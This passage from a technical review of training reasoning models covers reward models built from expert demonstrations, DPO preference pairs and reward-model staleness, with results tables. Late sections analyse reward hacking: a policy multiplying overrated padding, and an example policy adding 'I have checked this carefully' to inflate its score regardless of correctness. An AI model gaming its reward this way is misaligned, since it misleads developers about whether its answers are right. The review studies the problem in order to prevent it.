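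Planted errors matter more when the reward model has no other information about correctness. In the paper's first version, which did not sort by answer, adding them raised the pass@1 of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K from 31% to 49%. They also help in the house-style example. If the positives are all expert solutions, and the negatives are half policy solutions and half damaged expert solutions, a right answer in the policy's style now correctly scores higher (−1.25) than a wrong answer in the house style (−2.32). But a right answer in the house style scores +3.89, so the policy still has a strong incentive to copy the style.

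The first version's reward also shows signs of this. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy, the reward correlated about as strongly with following the required output format (0.38) and giving a whole number as the answer (0.39) as it did with correctness (0.38). The expert solutions all followed the format, so formatting helped identify who wrote a solution. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the reward correlated more strongly with correctness (0.30) than with any of the formatting measures (at most 0.21). Planted errors alone therefore reduced the source shortcut for the 8-billion-parameter model but left it largely in place for the 3-billion-parameter one.

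### R-AIRL's results against imitation and an answer check

The first version of R-AIRL beat SFT at pass@1 with only one of four models. The revised version beat SFT in seven of nine settings, each pairing one of three models with GSM8K, MMLU-Pro or MedReason.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model appears in both versions. Its pass@1 on GSM8K with R-AIRL rose from 71% in the first version to 85.8% in the revised one. Training on an answer check gave 88% and 89.0%, so the gap narrowed from 17 points to about three. Other changes in the revision may have helped, but answer agreement is the most likely cause, given the 25-point gain in the smaller model.

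In all nine settings, the answer check still did better than even the best of R-AIRL's three forms, which gave rewards at the end of a solution, at intervals or on every token.

### Agreement with the expert is an answer check

On GSM8K, the demonstrations contain the answer key, and the same program can compare the policy's final number with the expert's or with the key. Fanconi and colleagues present R-AIRL as learning from demonstrations, and Bou and colleagues describe it as avoiding verifiers, but that description is too generous for the benchmarks in these experiments.

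The two checks differ only when the expert is wrong. If the expert is wrong on one problem in twenty, the rule marks the policy's right answers to those problems as negative, and marks its wrong answers as positive when they match the expert's mistake. This label noise is small compared with the information in the labels.

R-AIRL should therefore be compared with the answer check, which beat it every time. On these tasks, a developer should use the check directly as the reward, unless they also want a reward model for reranking.

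Agreement is much harder to establish when answers are long. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so comparing them requires unit tests, and two good essays may reach different conclusions. In such cases R-AIRL loses its agreement labels, which are its most valuable part, and has only the planted errors left. A script can break an arithmetic solution by changing a digit, but no equally simple edit makes an essay worse without making it look different. The critic that Cai and colleagues train doesn't need agreement labels, because it compares the expert's answer directly with the policy's.

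### Why a plain split can work for short answers

The plain split worked poorly for R-AIRL, but Bou and colleagues used one and did as well as an answer check. Their judge receives only the final answer, whereas R-AIRL's reward model scores the whole worked solution, where style can vary far more. Bou and colleagues' larger judges and longer runs may also have helped, since the first version of R-AIRL used reward models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 500 steps. But even their 0.6-billion-parameter judge did well on multiplication, so the short answers probably matter more than the size.

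Bou and colleagues also measured how much a check adds to such a judge. They multiplied the judge's score by the check's result, as in VARL, and compared this with using a judge of the same size alone.

| Task | Judge alone (%) | Judge and answer check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 86.1 | 92.5 |
| Countdown-Code | 71.8 | 85.4 |
| Chemical formulas | 77.3 | 77.6 |

The check helped a good deal on the first two tasks, even though the runs without it were longer. It added almost nothing on chemical formulas. A small judge can learn part of what a check would provide, but how much depends on the task. A developer who has a check gains no accuracy by leaving it out on these tasks.

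As a small precaution, they also give malformed outputs a reward of zero and don't use them as negative examples when training the judge. Otherwise, stray reasoning could end up in the text that the judge scores, and the judge could use it to recognise the policy's answers.

### Changing the experts and adding the policy's solutions

Wu and colleagues also count the policy's correct solutions as expert data and use only its failures as negatives. They did this after seeing unstable training in early experiments.

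To test it, they trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model again without counting its own correct solutions as expert data. The table gives accuracy in percent. Minerva Math contains quantitative science questions, and OlympiadBench contains problems from science and mathematics olympiads.

| Benchmark | With the policy's correct solutions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 62.4 | 61.4 |
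| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Minerva Math | 27.2 | 31.6 |
| AMC | 38.5 | 34.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.3 | 27.6 |
| Average | 33.5 | 31.7 |

The full method is 4.4 points worse on Minerva Math, although Wu and colleagues write that it is consistently better. Most of its lead in the averages comes from AIME, where the difference is two problems out of 30. Without AIME, it leads by only half a point. The result supports the same conclusion as R-AIRL's ablation but is much weaker evidence.

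The effect should be smaller here because Wu and colleagues' policy gets most of its reward from the answer check, which limits the damage from a reward model that favors Claude's style. In R-AIRL, correctness influences the policy's reward only through the labels. Wu and colleagues also do not make clear whether they used the excluded solutions as negative examples or dropped them from the data. The difference matters because labeling a correct solution as negative teaches the reward model something false about correctness, while dropping it only removes information.

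In another test, Wu and colleagues replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with DeepSeek-R1, an open model, as the source of expert solutions. The results on the mathematics benchmarks were comparable. This helps developers who can't use a closed model's output, and it suggests that the choice between two strong experts matters little in this set-up. The two experts probably differ in style, since the paper mentions DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning with redundant steps. However, the policy's correct solutions and the answer check would both hide a difference between the experts, so the choice might matter more in a set-up without them.

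They also drop problems on which the policy's accuracy is above 80% or below 20%, which affects what outside solutions can contribute. With four attempts per problem, this keeps the problems with one, two or three successes, so each provides policy solutions for both sets. But it also discards Claude's solutions to the problems the policy cannot solve, for which the policy has no correct solutions of its own.

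The best proportion of outside to policy solutions among the positives remains unknown, because neither these experiments nor Sun and van der Schaar's chat experiments compare a range of proportions while holding everything else fixed.

### The negatives decide what the reward model learns

In VARL, Damani and colleagues do the opposite and use only the policy's correct solutions as negatives. In the house-style example, both kinds of policy solution in the negatives are correct, so correctness hardly helps to separate the sets. The house style still raises the reward by 5.14 points, so the discriminator relies mainly on style.

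This suits VARL because its answer check already tests for correctness. Its expected reward equals the policy's pass rate times the average discriminator score of the solutions that pass, so training the discriminator on failures would only divert it towards separating correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The same expert solutions can thus produce quite different rewards:

| Positive examples | Negative examples | What separates them |
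|---|---|---|
| Expert solutions | All policy solutions | Style and correctness |
| Expert solutions | Correct policy solutions | Mainly style |
| Expert solutions and correct policy solutions | Failed policy solutions | Correctness, and some style |
| Expert solutions and correct policy solutions | Failed policy solutions and expert solutions with planted errors | Mainly correctness |

The second row suits a developer who wants human-like edits from a policy that already has unit tests. The last row is better for a reward model that must judge correctness by itself.

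### Making the negatives harder

A reward model learns little from negative examples it can easily reject. Solutions to other problems are the easiest negative examples to obtain, but *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* points out that they are often too easy to reject because they have nothing to do with the problem at hand. It also warns that artificial errors can leave superficial traces that a reward model may exploit.

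Planting errors in arithmetic can leave inconsistencies between steps. If a program changes "4 × 12 = 48" to "4 × 12 = 47" but leaves the next line as "48 − 30 = 18", the 47 no longer matches the 48. A reward model could learn to detect such mismatches without learning to multiply. The policy's real mistakes usually carry through to later steps, so detecting mismatches would not help find them.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids the mismatch by making the later steps consistent with the error. Each training pair contains a correct solution and a damaged one, and a symbolic program controls and verifies where the first mistake occurs. For the baker's problem, the damaged solution might claim that 48 − 30 = 28, take half of 28 and conclude that 14 rolls are left. Every later step follows from the one before it, so the only way to find the mistake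 is to check the subtraction.

On logical reasoning benchmarks, training on these pairs made a reward model better at choosing the best of eight solutions. It was still much worse at finding the first error than at judging whether a single step was valid. The planted mistakes come from a fixed set of templates, which may not cover the errors that language models make in free text. The approach also needs problems with an explicit logical form, since a program has to confirm that the planted step is wrong.

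*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* instead takes its hard negatives from correct solutions, using a later step as a negative example for an earlier position. After "4 × 12 = 48 rolls", the positive example is "48 − 30 = 18 after the morning", and the negative could be "Half of 18 is 9, so 18 − 9 = 9 are left". The arithmetic in the negative is right, but no earlier step has produced the 18. The reward model therefore has to assess whether a step makes sense at that point in the solution.

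This method expanded about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on single steps, to about 220,000 without further human labelling. Both steps in each added pair come from the same solution, so the reward model can't use differences between writers to tell which step is preferred. However, some of the labels may be wrong. For example, if a problem asks for the total price of some apples and some pears, a solver can price either fruit first, so the later step would also be good in the earlier position.

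Errors can also come from a model trained to make them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to write faulty reasoning that deceives the reward model, while the reward model learns to detect it. The faults become harder to spot as training goes on. Averaged over several mathematics benchmarks, the resulting reward model improved the accuracy of the model solving the problems by 3.4 points more than the strongest competing reward model did. On tasks unlike the training data, the gain was 5.3 points. This kind of method needs a reliable way to confirm that the reasoning is faulty, because the easiest way for the generator to get a high score from a good reward model is to write a correct solution.

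Wu and colleagues get harder negatives through their importance weights, which make the reward model learn most from the failures it currently rates too highly. The weighted version did better on all the mathematics benchmarks than an unweighted version that updated the policy more often.

Harder negatives are of little use to a reward model that can't detect their errors. With planted errors in the training data and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, the first version of R-AIRL reached 66% on GSM8K using a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model and 71% using a 1.5-billion-parameter one. It reached only 65% with a mathematics-specialised version of the larger reward model, so skill at solving problems does not automatically help with scoring solutions.

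Wu and colleagues found a similar effect of size. When they halved the size of the reward model for the 3-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 33.5% to 31.8%. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, using a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy from 41.6% to 38.7%. The answer check alone had given 31.7% and 38.4%, so shrinking the reward models removed almost all of the benefit from Claude's solutions.

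## Choosing the preferred solution in preference pairs

A preference pair marks one of two solutions as better. Developers can use these pairs to train a separate reward model, as V-STaR does, but most research on reasoning uses them to train the policy itself with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In both cases, the developer has to decide what to prefer, which could be an outside solution, one of the policy's own correct attempts, or a single corrected step.

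### From preferences to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that the chance of preferring one solution to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred solution, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the function that GAD's discriminator uses to convert a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred solution scores 1 point higher, the probability is 0.73.

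DPO trains no separate reward model. It uses the earlier result that, for the best policy under a penalty for drift from a reference policy, $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant. Subtracting one solution's reward from another's removes the constant. The loss for a pair is therefore

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

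PRIME scores solutions with the same log-ratio, but takes it from a separate model. In DPO the policy is its own reward model, so one update trains both. Each update pushes the preferred solution's log-probability up and the rejected one's down with equal strength. That strength falls as the preferred solution's reward lead grows, from 0.5 when the rewards are equal to 0.12 when the lead is 2. Wu and colleagues point out that DPO treats a whole solution as one action, so it doesn't consider the separate steps.

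The source of the two solutions determines what this reward measures. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, suppose that the preferred solutions come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. The policy with the lowest loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

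This holds even if the Bradley–Terry assumption is false. DPO behaves as if the reward were $\log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y))$, the same log-ratio that a discriminator learns. So if an expert wrote all the preferred solutions and the policy wrote all the rejected ones, DPO can use the same shortcut of rewarding solutions for their source. If the policy wrote both, a wording habit affects the reward only when it is more common in the preferred solutions.

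### An outside solution against the policy's own attempt

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which needs only the demonstrations from SFT. For each prompt, the demonstration is the preferred answer and the policy's own answer is the rejected one. After each round, the updated policy generates new rejected answers. The loss is the DPO loss, with the previous round's policy as the reference and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

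The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT on about 200,000 chat dialogues from OpenAI models. SPIN took 50,000 prompts from the same collection. In one example, the model invented exact percentages for how commuters travel in Southampton before SPIN. After one round of SPIN, it described the city's transport without figures, as the demonstration did.

The paper proves that training stops changing the policy only when the policy's distribution matches that of the demonstrations. If each round reached the lowest possible loss, the new policy would be proportional to $p_t(y)\,(p_{\text{data}}(y)/p_t(y))^{1/\lambda}$, where $p_t$ is the old policy and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the demonstrations' distribution. If 60% of the demonstrations are concise but only 30% of the policy's answers are, one such round raises the policy's share of concise answers to 60%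 with $\lambda=1$ and to 45% with $\lambda=2$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the share overshoots to 84%, and the next round returns it to 30%. Real training stops well short of the lowest loss, but the paper recommends a larger $\lambda$ as the policy nears its target, to keep training stable.

SPIN never checks whether an answer is right. It rejects the policy's answer even when that answer is as good as the demonstration, and the policy can't improve beyond the demonstrations. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) mentions that limit and describes SPIN's gains on reasoning tasks as modest.

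### The policy's right answer against its wrong one

Pang and colleagues' own method pairs two solutions from the policy and prefers the one with the correct final answer. They trained Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B Chat on the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. In each round, the policy generated 30 solutions per problem. A program checked their final answers and formed 10 pairs per problem, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. The updated policy then generated the solutions for the next round.

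The solutions all came from the policy, except on GSM8K. There, the human-written solution was added to the policy's correct ones so that problems the policy always failed still had a preferred solution.

The loss has a second part, a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which amounts to SFT on the preferred solution:

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the solution's length in tokens, and $\alpha$, which they set to 1, balances the two parts. The table gives accuracy in percent. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

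| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO without the NLL term | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with the NLL term, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the NLL term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

Training on both right and wrong solutions gave 7.9 points higher accuracy on GSM8K than SFT on the right ones alone. Pang and colleagues found that SFT had raised the probability of the wrong solutions almost as much as the right ones, presumably because they were worded so similarly. SFT on the human-written solutions reached only 63.5%.

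Pairs from new attempts helped more than extra pairs from old ones. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8% on GSM8K, while a second round gave 78.0%. But the gains shrank with each round, and the fourth added only half a point. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs also fell, from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third, because the policy no longer got enough questions wrong.

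Preference training can have benefits other than a higher pass@1. *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) added a DPO step to a loop like STaR's, using Flan-T5-Large, a small Google model. The step barely changed pass@1, but it clearly raised the chance that at least one of ten attempts was right. The policy therefore produced more correct solutions for the next round of SFT.

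### When the preferred solution becomes less likely

Plain DPO did not improve Llama's performance on MATH. This may be because, without the NLL term, training barely raised the log-probability of the preferred solutions, as Pang and colleagues found on both MATH and ARC-Challenge. On GSM8K, that log-probability fell, and it fell further when the policy had been through SFT first, even though the gap between preferred and rejected solutions kept growing. Researchers call this fall likelihood displacement.

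The loss allows it because it depends only on the gap. Take a correct solution of 50 tokens with a log-probability of −20 and a wrong one with −22, and set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\alpha$ to 1. Here are two possible results of training:

| | Preferred, log-probability | Rejected, log-probability | DPO loss | DPO loss plus NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −22 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| Both become less likely | −25 | −47 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
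| Preferred becomes more likely | −15 | −37 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

In the second row, the preferred solution's log-probability has dropped by 5 and the rejected one's by 25. The difference of 20, multiplied by $\beta$, gives a lead of 2 and a loss of 0.13, even though the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the correct solution. The probability taken from both solutions has gone to other texts, which may also be wrong. DPO gives the third row the same loss, although the correct solution has become about 150 times more likely. Adding the NLL term makes the third row's total loss 0.2 lower than the second's, which favors the better outcome. But the second row's total is also lower than before training, so the policy can still move toward the worse outcome.

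Displacement happens because a language model uses the same parameters to produce both the preferred and the rejected solution. A right and a wrong solution to the baker's problem may be identical up to the last line, so an update that makes the wrong one less likely can easily make the right one less likely too. If every solution had its own adjustable score instead, raising the preferred one's score and lowering the rejected one's by the same amount would always make the preferred one more likely.

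### A single corrected step

Sharing a beginning causes another difficulty. If a solution goes wrong only at its fourth step, DPO still rejects the first three. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, apply the loss to one step at a time, after a shared and correct beginning. Their data comes from three stages:

1. The policy solves problems in numbered steps, and a program keeps the solutions with wrong final answers.
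2. A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected one.
3. The policy continues several times from the point just before the error. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the preferred one.

In the baker's problem, both versions might begin with "4 × 12 = 48" and "48 − 30 = 18". The rejected step is "half of 18 is 8", and the preferred one is "half of 18 is 9". Training neither rewards nor penalizes the shared steps. A continuation can reach the right answer through a bad step, so Lai and colleagues also filter the preferred steps by hand or with GPT-4.

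One experiment compared preferred steps written by the policy with GPT-4's corrections of the wrong steps, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model after SFT. The table gives accuracy on the 5,000 test problems in MATH. The comparisons with plain DPO used 5,000 pairs.

| Training after SFT | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2 72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 61.7 |
| DPO on whole solutions | 55.0 | 62.5 |
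| Step-DPO, policy's own steps | 55.8 | 64.1 |
| Step-DPO, GPT-4's steps | 55.1 | Not tested |

They attribute this to the policy giving GPT-4's steps a much lower probability to begin with, which training then struggles to raise. This is plausible, but the policy's own steps led by only 0.7 points, or 35 problems, in one comparison on one model. That is about the sampling error in a single score. The abstract also applies the conclusion to steps written by people, which the experiment did not include. Although the method uses the policy's own text, it still needed a strong judge to find the errors.

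The 1.6-point gain over whole-solution DPO on the 72-billion-parameter model is more convincing. Later work has built on the idea. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains on every step instead of only the first error, using rewards from an automatic process reward model. In *GPO* (2025), a form of DPO that concentrates on critical steps scored higher than plain DPO throughout the paper's comparison.

*GPO* also offers a theoretical reason to take both steps from the policy. Suppose the policy writes both continuations of the same beginning, and the preferred one is the one with the higher advantage, meaning the larger change in the chance of a right answer. DPO on these steps then has the same optimum as training the policy on its own steps with each one weighted by

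$$\exp\left(\frac{A}{\beta}\right)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Say the policy has a 50% chance of success once it has reached 18 rolls. Taking half of 18 raises that to 90%, and taking half of 48 lowers it to 1%. With $\beta=0.5$, the first step gets a weight of 2.2 and the second 0.38. Only the effect on success counts, and the writer's style never enters. The result doesn't cover steps by GPT-4, because the policy did not sample them.

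Replacing GPT-4's judgements with automatic labels brings back an older weakness, which is that a mistake may be labelled correct if the policy can repair it. The Step-DPO baseline in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has this weakness because its labels came from a Math-Shepherd reward model. The paper's own preference method had the best accuracy on the two benchmarks close to its training data, one of which was DeepMath. On GSM8K, it did somewhat worse than methods that sample several answers from the original model.

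### Why DPO on expert answers failed in RARO's comparison

Cai and colleagues used iterative DPO as one of the baselines for RARO, their method that uses a critic to compare answers. They started from the policy after SFT and ran three rounds. In each round, they sampled one response per question and marked the expert's answer as preferred, regardless of correctness. SPIN chooses pairs the same way, but here the problems have known answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

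| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 33.2 | 34.2 | 31.9 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 32.8 |

On the 635 test problems, DPO never beat the SFT model it started from. At 7B, its best round scored 7.3 points below the untrained model and 5.4 below SFT, or about 46 and 34 fewer problems solved. The poetry results were more erratic. The 3B model's win rate against published poems reached 6.6% in the third round, compared with 2.3% for SFT, while the 1.5B model's quality score fell from 48.6 to 10.3 between the first two rounds.

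Cai and colleagues did not look for the cause, and there are several candidates.

The labels carry little information about correctness. After SFT, the 7B model solved about four in ten test problems, so if it was equally accurate on the training problems, about four pairs in ten compare two correct answers. Such a pair has no effect if the two texts are identical, but if one uses "1/2" and the other "0.5", DPO learns a preference about notation.

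Pairs that can be told apart by style are a more serious problem, but they probably matter more for poetry than for DeepMath, where a bare answer has little style. DeepMath has a related fault, because Cai and colleagues had discarded the worked reasoning from the preferred answers. Whenever the policy reasoned before answering, DPO could distinguish the rejected response by the presence of reasoning.

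Short answers also make likelihood displacement more likely. "y = x" and "y = 2x" are nearly the same text, so lowering the probability of one may well lower the probability of the other. Pang and colleagues saw a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability when DPO started from an SFT model, as it did here, and Cai and colleagues' published settings list no weight for an NLL term. A developer could test this explanation with little extra compute by tracking the log-probability of the expert answers during training.

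A theorem by Pan and colleagues suggests that this design would have offered little benefit even without these faults. They consider pairs in which the preferred answer is fixed and comes from an outside source, while the rejected answer is freshly sampled from the current policy. For small $\beta$, every pair starts with about the same weight. Training then pushes down each of the policy's answers in proportion to how often the policy writes it, which on average leaves the probabilities unchanged. The result is close to SFT on the preferred answers, with a mild penalty for drift. In their experiment, the two methods scored 79.7% and 79.5% on GSM8K.

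The first round on Countdown fits this prediction, with 40.4% against 40.7% for SFT, but the later rounds and the DeepMath results do not. This may be because Cai and colleagues sampled the rejected responses once per round, so the push against those responses stops averaging out as the policy moves away from them.

### Whether source or quality matters more

Two sets of results seem to conflict. *3D-Properties* (2024) tested all four combinations of on-policy text, which the policy wrote, and off-policy text, which it did not, as the preferred and rejected responses. Training was most stable and worked best when the policy wrote both. Preferring the dataset's correct solution to the policy's wrong one, a common practice in mathematics, was detrimental. Lai and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion.

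Pan and colleagues conclude instead that the quality of the preferred answer matters most. They started from an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, they collected answers from various models and used a separate reward model to rank them in five tiers. They then varied either the preferred or the rejected answer while keeping the other fixed. These are the results with 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset. AlpacaEval scores are win rates for chat answers, adjusted for length.

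| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |

For chat, the conclusion that the preferred answer matters more than the rejected one is well supported. Improving the preferred answer from low to best raises the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, while improving the rejected answer from worst to high lowers it by 2.9. On GSM8K, the same two changes add 1.1 and 1.4 points. Pan and colleagues report that scores rise steadily on every benchmark as the preferred answers improve, but the GSM8K score dips at the medium tier. Their data therefore doesn't show that the preferred answer matters more in mathematics.

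The studies also differed in what they varied. *3D-Properties* and Lai and colleagues varied who wrote the text. Pan and colleagues varied its quality, and never used the policy's own answers as the preferred ones. In mathematics, a correct answer from the policy and one from an expert may be equally good by any check, leaving the writer as the main difference between them. In chat, a better writer usually produces a better answer, so the gain in quality from an outside source can outweigh the drawback of its unfamiliar style.

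The finding that rejected answers matter little has similar limits. Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the rejected answers, whereas Pang and colleagues compared training with and without rejected solutions and found that including them helped a great deal. A mediocre rejected answer may work as well as a terrible one if it contains the kind of mistake the policy makes.

Pan and colleagues' last experiment, in which they mixed in rejected answers written by the policy, is consistent with this. With good preferred answers, a 10% share of these rejected answers raised GSM8K accuracy from 80.8% to 82.2%, the highest in the paper, and AlpacaEval from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poor preferred answers, the gains were only 0.7 and 1.9 points. They did not raise the share above 20%, because earlier work had found that too much on-policy text can make training unstable. *3D-Properties* instead reported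 that training was steadiest when all the text was on-policy, but there the policy also wrote the preferred answers.

For maths problems whose answers can be checked, the evidence favours pairing the policy's own correct and incorrect solutions and adding an NLL term to the loss. An outside solution is most useful as the preferred answer to a problem that the policy always fails, which is where Pang and colleagues needed human-written solutions. They leave open whether the NLL term is necessary when the solutions come from other models, because they designed it for text to which the policy already assigns fairly high probability.

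## Keeping training stable as the model changes

DPO trains the policy and its implicit reward together. A separate reward model can become outdated because it learns from solutions written at one point in training and then scores what the policy writes later.

### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

Every reward model overrates some solutions, and reinforcement learning makes those solutions more common. Suppose 1% of the policy's solutions contain a kind of padding that the reward model overrates by 2 points. If training penalizes drift from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with strength $\beta$, the best policy gives each solution a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. With $\beta=0.5$, the 2 extra points multiply the weight of the padded solutions by about 55, and their share rises from 1% to 36%. With $\beta=1$, it rises only to 7%, but the stronger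 penalty also limits real improvement.

The reward model was trained on few padded solutions, so it had little chance to learn to give them lower scores. Cui and colleagues call the result overoptimisation or reward hacking, and they attribute it to distribution shift.

### Fixed and updated reward models compared

The obvious remedy is to keep training the reward model on the policy's latest solutions. PRIME does this every round, using labels from the answer check, and Cui and colleagues conclude from their analysis that these updates are key to its success. Updating is harder for a reward model that needs step labels, because Cui and colleagues estimate that getting them from continuations takes about ten times as many samples. In the chat experiment by Wiliński and colleagues, answers grew much longer with a frozen discriminator, which also supports updating.

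The comparison by Jin and colleagues is less clear-cut. They tested PRIME and AIRL-S against two fixed process reward models, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | Updated in training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, Mistral 7B | No | 13.3 | 50.6 | 76.8 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek data | No | 16.7 | 56.6 | 78.8 | 50.7 |
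| PRIME | Yes | 16.7 | 55.4 | 78.4 | 50.2 |
| AIRL-S | Yes | 26.7 | 59.0 | 80.2 | 55.3 |

PRIME did no better than the stronger fixed model, so updating does not guarantee an advantage. AIRL-S beat the same fixed model by 4.6 points on average, but 3.3 of those points come from three AIME problems. The fixed and updated models also differ in size, origin and labels, so the table does not isolate the effect of updating.

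A reward model can also be a poor match for the policy before the policy changes. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) first trained a process reward model for a version of Google's PaLM 2 on PRM800K, which contains human step labels for solutions by GPT-4. They found the data largely ineffective, and even reranking was enough to exploit the reward model.

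Reranking leaves the policy unchanged, but a single overrated solution can outrank all the correct ones. If a reward model badly overrates 1% of solutions, a set of 16 contains at least one of them 15% of the time, and a set of 64 does 47% of the time.

Snell and colleagues suspect that the difference between GPT-4's solutions and PaLM 2's caused the failure. They switched to step labels estimated from PaLM 2's own continuations. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) claims more generally that process reward models are more accurate on the policy they were trained for and often wrong on others. It cites Snell and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

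### Why updating causes its own problems

An updated reward model gives the policy a moving target. If it learns only from the latest solutions, the two models can go round in circles:

1. The policy starts ending its solutions with "I have checked this carefully", which raises its score whether or not the answer is right.
2. Wrong solutions with this ending become common among the negative examples, and the reward model learns to score the ending low.
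3. The policy drops the ending and begins to restate the problem at length, which now scores well.
4. The latest solutions no longer contain the old ending, so the reward model gradually forgets to penalise it, and the policy can return to it.

Cai and colleagues found that RARO's policy cycled through a fixed set of strategies in this way. GAN discriminators have the same weakness, known as catastrophic forgetting.

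Stability also depends on how quickly the discriminator learns relative to the policy. Fanconi and colleagues warn that a single discriminator update for each policy update leaves the discriminator under-trained, which makes its rewards noisy and easier to exploit. But a discriminator can also fit the latest samples too closely. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work on image generators in which powerful discriminators overfitted to temporary quirks in the generator's output.

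### Warm-up, extra updates and stored examples

R-AIRL and RARO handle these problems differently:

| | R-AIRL | RARO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's training before the policy starts | 250 steps | None |
| Updates | Three of the reward model for each one of the policy | One joint update of the shared model |
| Stored examples | The 50 most recent batches | All past expert and policy answers |
| Limits on the reward | Clipped log-odds | Fixed values for a win, a tie and a loss |

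During R-AIRL's warm-up, the discriminator learns from the untrained policy's solutions, so that the policy's first updates aren't based on an almost random reward. By the end of the 400-step main phase, the discriminator has had 1,450 updates and the policy has had 400. The discriminator's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also starts at twice the policy's. AIRL-S updates each model once per round but gives the reward model four times the policy's learning rate.

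RARO has no warm-up, but Cai and colleagues suggest training the critic in advance as a possible improvement.

Training on stored examples helps keep the reward model from forgetting the policy's earlier tricks. RARO draws half of the critic's pairs from its buffer and half from the current batch, so the critic keeps training on every trick the policy has tried. The policy itself trains only on new answers. R-AIRL's buffer discards examples of a trick once 50 newer batches have replaced them. AIRL-S stores only correct solutions, so its buffer gives the reward model positive examples but no examples of old tricks that led to wrong answers.

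Fanconi and colleagues did not remove the warm-up, the extra updates or the buffer one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes to R-AIRL. They did test clipping, which replaces any token reward beyond a set limit with that limit. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained on GSM8K.

| Limits on the token reward | pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54 |
| −1 to 1 | 57 |
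| −3 to 3 | 54 |
| −5 to 5 | 58 |
| −10 to 10 | 52 |
| No limits | 58 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, and there is no trend. Training without clipping did as well as the best setting. One reason may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the overall scale of the rewards makes no difference and clipping matters only when a few scores are extreme. Every run used the buffer and the extra discriminator updates, and clipping might matter more without them.

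The number of solutions per problem had a similarly modest effect. The policy reached 53% with four, 58% with eight and 57% with sixteen.

### What happens when RARO loses a component

Cai and colleagues did remove RARO's components one at a time, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath.

| Component removed | Accuracy (%) | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | Steady improvement |
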